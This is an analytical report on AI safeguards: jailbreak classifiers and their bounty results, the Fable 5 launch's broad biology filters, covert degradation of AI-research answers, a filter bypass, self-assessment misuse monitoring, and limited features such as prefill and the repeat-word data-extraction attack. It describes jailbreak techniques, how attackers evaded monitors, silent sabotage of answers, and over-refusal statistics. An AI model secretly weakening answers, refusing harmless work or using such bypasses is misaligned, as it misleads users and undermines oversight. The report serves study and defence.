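A later version, trained only on chemical weapons, was much less disruptive. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

However, the paid attackers never faced this version, so the best evidence of security and the low refusal rate come from different filters. The researchers also built an improved filter for the full range of weapons in the trial. It had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic, and it stopped more attacks than the early version did when both were tested on a sample of the old attacks. That comparison is biased towards the improved filter, because the attackers had designed those attacks against the early version.

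The filters also block some users more often than average. When Sharma and colleagues tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, the model itself refused 3.6% and the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, and 1.50% of the easier questions in MMLU. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of security, so some of the over-refusal came from the classifiers' poor understanding of chemistry.

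### Reading the request and answer together

Attackers found ways to exploit filters that check only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attacks hid pieces of a request in a longer harmless text, while others made the model answer in terms that made sense only alongside the request. The researchers therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request.

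The researchers set the filter's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and did the same for the older design. Paid attackers then tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack method produced answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table also includes two systems they built later that use less compute.

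| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Refusals on real traffic (%) | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Activation probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

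The exchange classifier had two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the older design's rate. But only about four would have been expected at the older rate, so the difference could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. That is better evidence of an improvement, though the researchers also changed some of the questions and the rewards between trials.

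The cheaper systems save money by checking most conversations only lightly. In the final system, an activation probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The probe costs almost nothing to run, but by itself it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their own build of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so refusals fell by less than that comparison suggests, and by much less than cost did.

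No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the reward programme did find some for the two-stage system in the third row, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The rule about ciphers

These classifiers mostly judge the subject of a conversation, but they also place a blanket restriction on its format. Sharma and colleagues instructed their input classifier to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, "regardless of the actual content", and any conversation that was completely unintelligible.

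The rule guards against answers in a private code, which an output classifier may be unable to read. It needs no list of codes, because it targets the attempt to teach one. But it would also catch a teacher who explains a cipher for a classroom puzzle, or a novelist who wants help with an invented language. It less clearly covers a programmer who pastes in some Base64, because the model can already read Base64. For comparison, the researchers built an output classifier with broader instructions to flag any answer written in a cipher. Read literally, those instructions would allow the model to decode Base64 into plain English but not to encode a file.

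Cunningham and colleagues also mention ciphers that their input classifiers learned to block. They built their final system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two Claude models that returned empty refusals when researchers tried to teach them an invented code in a prompt. Training classifiers to block ciphers may explain those refusals.

Neither paper reports how many harmless encoded requests the classifiers refused. The low refusal rates on ordinary traffic don't show this, because few people teach a chatbot a code. If users did so for a harmless reason in one conversation in 10,000, refusing every one of them would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

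### Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its filters restricted subjects rather than formats, so the case provides no direct evidence about disabling Base64, translation or role-play. But like a developer who refuses all Base64, Anthropic blocked many harmless requests to be surer of stopping the harmful ones. It also documented what happened next more fully than companies usually do.

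Claude Fable 5 was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and at some kinds of biology. A second version, Claude Mythos 5, used the same underlying model with some filters removed, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the user was notified and received an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a *fallback*.

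The filters resisted attack well in early tests. An external bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside tester sent harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The UK's AI Security Institute had less time but made some progress towards a universal jailbreak.

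Anthropic achieved this partly with a large safety margin. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related biology questions. For Fable 5 it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, and it later described the launch setting as blocking almost all biology queries. Bloomberg's headline focused on the missing cyber capabilities (*Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

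According to Anthropic, the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As with the chemistry questions in 2025, the average is a poor guide to how much the filters affected the users who triggered them most. A biology student would see fallbacks constantly, even though a novelist might never see one. The figure also counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries that the earlier weapons filter refused.

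Fortune (2026) reported that users had already accused Anthropic of blocking harmless requests on earlier models, and that Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, conceded that Fable 5 might also block some at first. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### The hidden safeguards

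The angriest complaints were about a restriction that users couldn't see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document described it. Fable 5 would still answer requests about developing advanced AI, but the system would make its answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

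Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for such research while hindering everyone else. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* notes that the stated target was narrower than AI research in general, covering work such as building the systems that train large models and designing the chips they run on.

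Anthropic reversed the decision within about a day. It made these safeguards visible, apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

Hidden restrictions have one advantage for security, because an attacker who sees no refusal doesn't know what to change. But honest users also don't know that their request was restricted, so they may rely on a bad answer or spend hours looking for their own mistake, when a visible refusal would have led them to try another tool. Defences that rewrite requests without notice have the same problem. The restriction affected 0.03% of traffic, so it would barely have shown up in any measure of over-refusal, and many tests would not have counted it at all because the model still gave an answer.

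### A bypass, export controls and a stricter filter

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

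Anthropic's tests suggested the bypass had exposed little of Fable 5's dangerous capabilities. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Neither Anthropic nor *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) gives a figure for the increase.

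The 99% applies to one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle others. The direct gain in security also seems small. A request that the classifier blocks goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found capable of doing the same work, so the block makes little difference unless Opus 4.8 refuses the request itself. Programmers faced more interruptions as a result, but they also got Fable 5 back, and Anthropic may have had no quicker way to satisfy the government.

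Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks, which could make such decisions more consistent. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A developer could score encoded requests similarly, by asking whether a code gives attackers anything they couldn't get from a plain request to a weaker model.

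### The argument over the safety margin

Anthropic defends the margin mainly by arguing that it keeps small filter failures from letting harmful requests through. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. Even a slight weakness in a filter that blocks only clearly harmful requests lets some of them through. If the filter also blocks a wide band of probably harmless requests, an attacker who gets slightly past it reaches only that band. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon bypass, which produced routine defensive work that the filter had blocked as a precaution.

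The company also argued that a broad filter let it release the model sooner, because refining the biology classifier first would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. It considered the possible harm severe enough to justify many false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that dangerous and beneficial biology can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. A sophisticated attacker can therefore present weapons work as ordinary research.

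Critics replied that the restrictions denied the model to people doing valuable work. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked a model that could not help with cancer and became "a bit dumb" about AI when asked about Alzheimer's disease. Neyshabur thinks concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows scientific progress. Clearly notifying every blocked user would not resolve this objection, because a cancer researcher would still lack the better model.

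The argument about an earlier release is convincing for a new model. A biologist whose requests went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, and could still use Fable 5 for everything else. But the argument doesn't justify disabling an ability that people already use. Programmers, for example, would no longer be able to decode Base64 with chatbots.

The argument about small failures applies here only in part. A margin helps when the classifier scores a harmful request slightly too low, because the score still falls within the blocked band. A request in a code that the classifier can't decode may score so low that even a wide margin around dangerous subjects won't catch it. The filter would have to decode the request or block it for being in code, as the rule about ciphers does.

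### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology were much less likely to trigger it, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

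Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It offered those users access through verification, which depends on who is asking and why, not only on the text of the request.

The size of the reduction suggests that Anthropic saw no need to divert most of the biology requests that Fable 5 had diverted since June. The company took about two months to describe those requests well enough for a classifier to let them through. Developers who refuse a format such as Base64 could also start with a broad refusal, collect the harmless requests it catches, and retrain. But they would have to keep looking for those requests, and a refused Base64 string attracts less attention than a refused question about cancer.

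Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't publish the rates at which it caught them before and after the update, so outsiders can't calculate how the update changed the harm gap. False positives fell, probably mostly because of better training, but some of the reduction could have come from accepting more risk.

### Fallback as a softer cost

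Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal, and independent tests support this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how testing companies struggled with Fable 5 in June. Vals AI scored the model in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The combined score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's filters had blocked, but it fell to 55.56%, in 94th place, when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure.

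The fallback therefore recovered nearly 38 percentage points on a test that mostly covers subjects Anthropic had restricted. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers a wider range of work, the two methods scored almost the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. As with the 5% of sessions, the loss was small on average but very large in a few subjects.

Falling back to another model recovers less performance on difficult work. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference.

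In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 automatically. Businesses using the API (the interface through which other software calls the model) received a refusal unless they had switched this fallback on, so the same filter would have seemed much harsher to a developer who didn't know about the setting.

Falling back to an older model might suit encoded text even better than biology. Decoding Base64 is easy, so a programmer would lose almost nothing if an older model did it. An attacker who hid a harmful request in the string would get at most the older model's help with it. This only adds security if the older model knows less about the dangerous subject or refuses more reliably, and nobody in these sources tested it. But harmless users would still get an answer, which avoids the worst feature of blanket refusal.

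### Testing a filtered model

Filters that divert requests also make it harder to find out how good a model is. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index, most of them science questions, went to Opus 4.8. It published a blended score, which put Fable 5 first. Vals AI reported refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, and Agents' Last Exam reported a rate of about 35% on its tasks.

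These testers also had trouble telling which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so they had to search the logs and sort the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests because Anthropic had begun keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to detect misuse, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

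A score that includes fallbacks describes what customers get but mixes two models. A score that leaves out the diverted tasks describes Fable 5 alone, but only on the subjects it is allowed to answer. Counting refusals as failures comes closest to what a business sees if it never turned the fallback on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, and it did so in July and August. Anyone comparing how much two defences reduce a model's performance therefore needs scores from the same date and separate counts of refusals and fallbacks in each subject.

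### Checking conversations after the answer

Anthropic also looks for misuse after the model has answered, which doesn't cause harmless requests to be refused. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction that the user doesn't see. Claude then states whether the conversation seems harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and explains its assessment in a sentence.

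On Fable 5, this *self-assessment* flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful and 94% of those marked as high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures compare it with another AI system's judgements, so harm that both missed would not lower the detection rates.

If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, self-assessment would still wrongly flag about 13 harmless conversations for each harmful one it caught. A filter would refuse all the flagged users, while a monitor would send their conversations to reviewers to sort by urgency, and most of the users would never notice they had been flagged.

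*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, gives further results from Anthropic's account. The method adds less than 2% to computing costs, because the system has already processed the conversation and the assessment is only about ten tokens long. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the model still caught nearly as many of those cases. This result is encouraging for defenders who can't foresee every kind of misuse, since NeuroFilter, the privacy detector that reads activations, had done poorly on harms outside its training.

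Self-assessment also comes close to the "safety-capability parity" that Wei and colleagues called for in 2023. If Claude can decode a request well enough to answer it, the assessing model can decode it too. This should help with codes that nobody has listed, though the available figures don't cover encoded conversations separately. But a jailbreak that misleads the model about a request might also mislead it when it assesses the conversation.

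According to 凤凰网, using the method as a live filter reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had triggered a block and try again. Anthropic therefore uses it offline. Each night, the system groups the flags by customer and refers accounts with several serious ones to the safety team. In one investigation, this uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

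Grouping flags by customer also helps against people who split a harmful project across many conversations, provided they use the same account. But reviewers look only after the model has answered, so they can stop a fraud that takes weeks but not someone who needs a single dangerous answer. Monitoring also reduces everyone's privacy, and people with confidential work may stay away, as the ARC Prize Foundation did over the retention rule. For decoding, translation and role-play, where most misuse is less dangerous than a weapon and nearly all use is harmless, monitoring may still be easier to justify than refusing everyone.

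## Case reports of product features withdrawn or limited

Classifiers and monitoring leave a model's abilities in place, but companies sometimes limit a harmless feature for all of a product's users. The table lists the cases that a provider's own pages or news reports confirm.

| What changed | When | Stated purpose | Who can avoid the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft capped the length of Bing conversations | February 2023 | Keeping the model from getting confused | Nobody, though Microsoft soon raised the cap |
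| ChatGPT began flagging requests to repeat a word forever | By December 2023 | Apparently none published | Nobody |
| Anthropic stopped letting developers write the start of Claude's answer | February 2026 | Newer models rarely need it | Developers who stay on older models |
| OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT setting that cuts off much of its access to the web | February 2026 | Preventing data theft | Anyone who leaves it off, unless an employer requires it |
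| Anthropic restricted edits to earlier parts of a conversation | From August 2026 | Making its models harder to copy | Developers with older accounts, on some models |

None of these companies seems to have presented its change as a defence against jailbreaks, although some of the changes probably make jailbreaks harder.

### Shorter conversations on Bing

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. People used it to refine a search over several questions, or to draft and revise poems, letters and stories. Later that month, in *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a cap of 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new conversation, in which the chatbot no longer had the earlier exchange.

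Microsoft limited Bing chats to five questions per session and said that very long conversations could confuse the model. The cap came days after media reports that some of Bing's answers were potentially dangerous, according to the Reuters article *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*.

According to Microsoft, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure doesn't show how many conversations the five-turn cap would cut short. If questions and replies each count as a message, 50 messages make 25 turns, and Microsoft gave no figure for conversations of 6 to 24 turns.

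Many users asked Microsoft to bring back longer conversations. Within days, it raised the limits to 6 turns per conversation and 60 turns per day, and announced in *The new Bing and Edge* that ordinary searches would soon stop counting towards the daily total. It added that its internal testing did not typically produce such long conversations, so it had learned of the problem from the public.

By June, Bing Chat's limits were 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Search Engine Roundtable reported that in September 2023 Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin wrote that nobody reached 30 turns and that the cap had become "more of a bot throttling mechanism". A cap therefore lasted at least seven months, but by September it hardly affected ordinary users.

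*The new Bing* (April 2023), Microsoft's account of its safety measures, lists the cap on conversation length as a remedy for "conversational drift", in which replies become repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone. It treats jailbreaks as a separate problem. A short limit might have hindered attacks that build up over many messages, but Microsoft did not report this effect.

### Repeating a word in ChatGPT

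In November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly could make it output text memorised in training, including people's personal details. In their most successful setup, more than 5% of the output was copied word for word, according to their summary, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*. This is a leak of private data rather than a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the user isn't asking for help with anything harmful.

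ChatGPT soon began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its rules, as 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. Neowin noted in *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* that OpenAI's written terms did not explicitly prohibit these requests. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly explained the change, though the researchers thanked the company for working with them on a remedy.

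Few people lost anything when the model began refusing to repeat a word forever. No answer can go on forever, and anyone who wants a page filled with one word, perhaps to test a layout, can copy and paste it. Because the refusal takes so little from users, it is worthwhile even if it prevents only a few leaks.

But it left the memorised text inside the model. The researchers said OpenAI had blocked an exploit (one way of attacking a system) without fixing the vulnerability that makes the exploit possible, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data*. In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood, two security engineers at Dropbox, reported to OpenAI that its filter on repetition was too narrow, and the company widened it within a week. Their account, *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), is the clearest record among these cases of a blocklist failing on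 a variation that nobody had listed. OpenAI could repair the filter quickly only because the people who found the gap reported it.

### The end of prefill in Claude

Until 2026, developers who used Claude through its API could write the first words of its answer and have the model continue from there. Anthropic called this *prefill*. For example, a developer might want a customer's details in JSON, a standard data format that programs can read. Claude might begin with a sentence such as "Here are the details you asked for", which would stop the program from reading the data. If the developer supplied the opening curly bracket, Claude would go straight to the data.

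Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefill, in which the developer writes the start of Claude's answer, for keeping Claude in character during long role-play. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was among the first models to return an error when a request ends with a partly written answer. Developers can still put complete answers earlier in the conversation, and older models still accept prefill.

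In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic lists replacements for the common uses.

| Use of prefill | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing the format of an answer | Structured outputs, or a clear instruction |
| Sorting text into set categories | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the permitted labels |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly, with software to remove any introduction that remains |
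| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | A clearly worded request |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A new message that quotes the end of the answer and asks Claude to go on |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages |

The *structured outputs* feature makes an answer follow a *schema*, a description of the fields it must contain. For data, this is arguably better than prefill, which fixes only the beginning of an answer. The feature was in public testing for two earlier Claude models, as Anthropic announced in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, so some developers could switch before they had to. The other replacements mostly depend on Claude following an instruction. Anthropic published no comparison of how well they work, and a writer who used prefill to keep a character's voice consistent may find a reminder less effective.

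Anthropic says it removed prefill because newer models follow instructions well enough to make it unnecessary for most purposes. The guide doesn't mention security. However, prefill is a known way around standard refusal training, as Pang and colleagues showed in tests on Llama.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, also treats the change as relevant to misuse. It describes prefilling part of an answer as more powerful than inserting complete answers earlier in the conversation. Anthropic still lets its own automated auditor use prefill, because this helps a little in getting the model to reveal information about itself. But it instructs the model that scores the tests not to count the resulting behaviour as an opportunity for real-world misuse, since customers can't use prefill. Outside researchers who depend on the public API can no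 longer test the model this way.

Prefill helped attackers get past justified refusals, but it also helped honest developers get past mistaken ones. Without it, developers have one fewer way around a mistaken refusal, so over-refusal hurts them more. Anthropic argues that Claude now makes better decisions about what to refuse. In its audit, Opus 4.6 had the lowest over-refusal rate of the Claude models compared, which partly supports this claim, but the audit did not specifically cover people who had relied on prefill.

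The limit has lasted. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for the later model Claude Fable 5.1 still lists prefill as an error.

### More limits on Claude's API

Anthropic has since removed other controls. According to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can no longer force that model to call a tool, such as a search function, instead of replying in text. They can describe in the prompt when Claude should use the tool, but this doesn't guarantee that it will. They also can't switch off *thinking*, the reasoning the model does before it answers, although they can reduce it with an "effort" setting.

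Anthropic gives no reason for either change there. Keeping thinking on might improve safety, because Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 found that the model complied with harmful requests more often when thinking was off. But the model also complied more often at low effort, which developers can still choose on Opus 5.5.

Anthropic was more open about its reason for restricting edits to conversations. A program that uses Claude's API sends back the earlier conversation with each new message, including an encrypted record of Claude's thinking. Developers often alter earlier messages, for example by replacing them with a summary to save space. On several models, accounts created since 31 August 2026 get an error if they alter anything that came before a thinking record they send back.

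Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking* that such edits are a common distillation technique. It acknowledges that they also have legitimate uses, and for the most common one it offers a feature that summarises old messages without breaking the rule. Developers can also have the system discard the affected thinking records, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens.

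Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among them. This spared established customers, who had the most software to rewrite. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to all accounts. The rule protects Anthropic's models from copying, though the company also argues that copied models may lack safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development.

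### An optional restriction in ChatGPT

OpenAI's strictest limits are optional. The company introduced them for business, education and healthcare customers in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), and extended them to personal accounts in June. They are meant to prevent data theft through prompt injection, such as a planted instruction to send a user's confidential documents to an attacker.

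Lockdown Mode blocks the last step, in which the data leaves OpenAI's systems. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. It can't do long research projects on the web, act on websites for the user or download files for analysis. Users can still upload files and generate images. OpenAI says most people don't need the setting and aims it at users such as executives and security teams.

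Lockdown Mode is much closer to security by design than to a filter that looks for suspicious wording, but it covers only the routes that OpenAI has closed. In its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the company warns that some risk may remain from apps the user has enabled, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

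Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single conversation, so they can get current information there and stay protected in their other conversations. Workplace administrators can assign the mode to particular employees and decide which apps those employees may use. OpenAI labels some of the features that remain available "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them.

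Users have a reason to turn on an optional restriction against prompt injection because they are the potential victims. A user attempting a jailbreak would leave such a restriction off. A restriction on decoding or role-play could therefore be optional only if someone else controlled the setting, such as a parent, an employer or the business that runs the chatbot.

### Microsoft's Prompt Shields

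With Microsoft's filter Prompt Shields, the business makes that choice. Unlike the changes to Bing, ChatGPT and Claude, the filter is explicitly a defence against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Microsoft's documentation from mid-2026 still lists role-play and encoding among the attacks the filter detects.

In *Prompt Shields*, Microsoft warns that its filter may miss some attacks and flag legitimate prompts, and advises customers to add other checks. Neither that page nor Microsoft's configuration guide gives a false-positive rate. Microsoft trained and tested the filter in eight languages, including Chinese, English and Spanish, and says its quality may vary in others. The eight do not include Hindi, Arabic or Bangla, so a business whose customers write in romanised forms of those languages would have to measure the errors itself.

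Microsoft suggests that businesses with too many false positives log suspected attacks instead of blocking them, and review which types of attack cause the mistakes. The review may be laborious, because Microsoft's example of the filter's output shows only whether a jailbreak was detected, not its type. The setup instructions also offer a single choice, to log or to block, for all attacks in users' prompts, so a storytelling service apparently can't allow role-play while blocking attempts to override its rules.

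Microsoft nevertheless recommends Prompt Shields for creative-writing platforms. The filter would block prompts likely to produce offensive content, and the writer would get suggested revisions. Because the role-play category is so broad, such a platform would be wise to log flagged prompts for a while before blocking any.

### How far these cases apply to general abilities

The limits on ChatGPT and Claude took little away from users, mainly because they closed only one way of using each product and left the underlying skill intact. Claude still writes JSON without prefill, and ChatGPT users can still get a repeated word by other means. A chatbot that refuses all Base64 can't help a programmer with that task at all, so these cases are poor precedents for blanket refusal of decoding, translation or role-play.

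Bing's cap affected a much broader activity than the removal of prefill did. Users could start a new conversation, but they lost the context they had built up. They objected, and Microsoft began loosening the cap within days. Prefill had better substitutes and has not returned. These two cases suggest, but don't establish, that providers find it easier to keep a restriction when users have another way to do the same work.

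Companies also have to announce changes that break their customers' software, but they can tighten a filter without telling anyone. The flag on requests to repeat a word became widely known because journalists tried the request themselves. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent API changes, and they don't show how often companies quietly restrict a harmless ability.

The greatest weakness of the evidence is the lack of figures from before and after each change. Anthropic hasn't published how many developers used prefill or how many attacks depended on it. OpenAI hasn't reported how many people turn on Lockdown Mode, how often they turn it off again, or how many thefts it has prevented. Even a fall in successful jailbreaks after the release of Opus 4.6 would be hard to interpret, because the model changed at the same time as the API. Anthropic could separate the two effects by running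 identical harmful requests with and without prefill on the same model, since its auditor can still use prefill. It could also run developers' old harmless tasks with prefill and with each replacement to measure any loss in performance.
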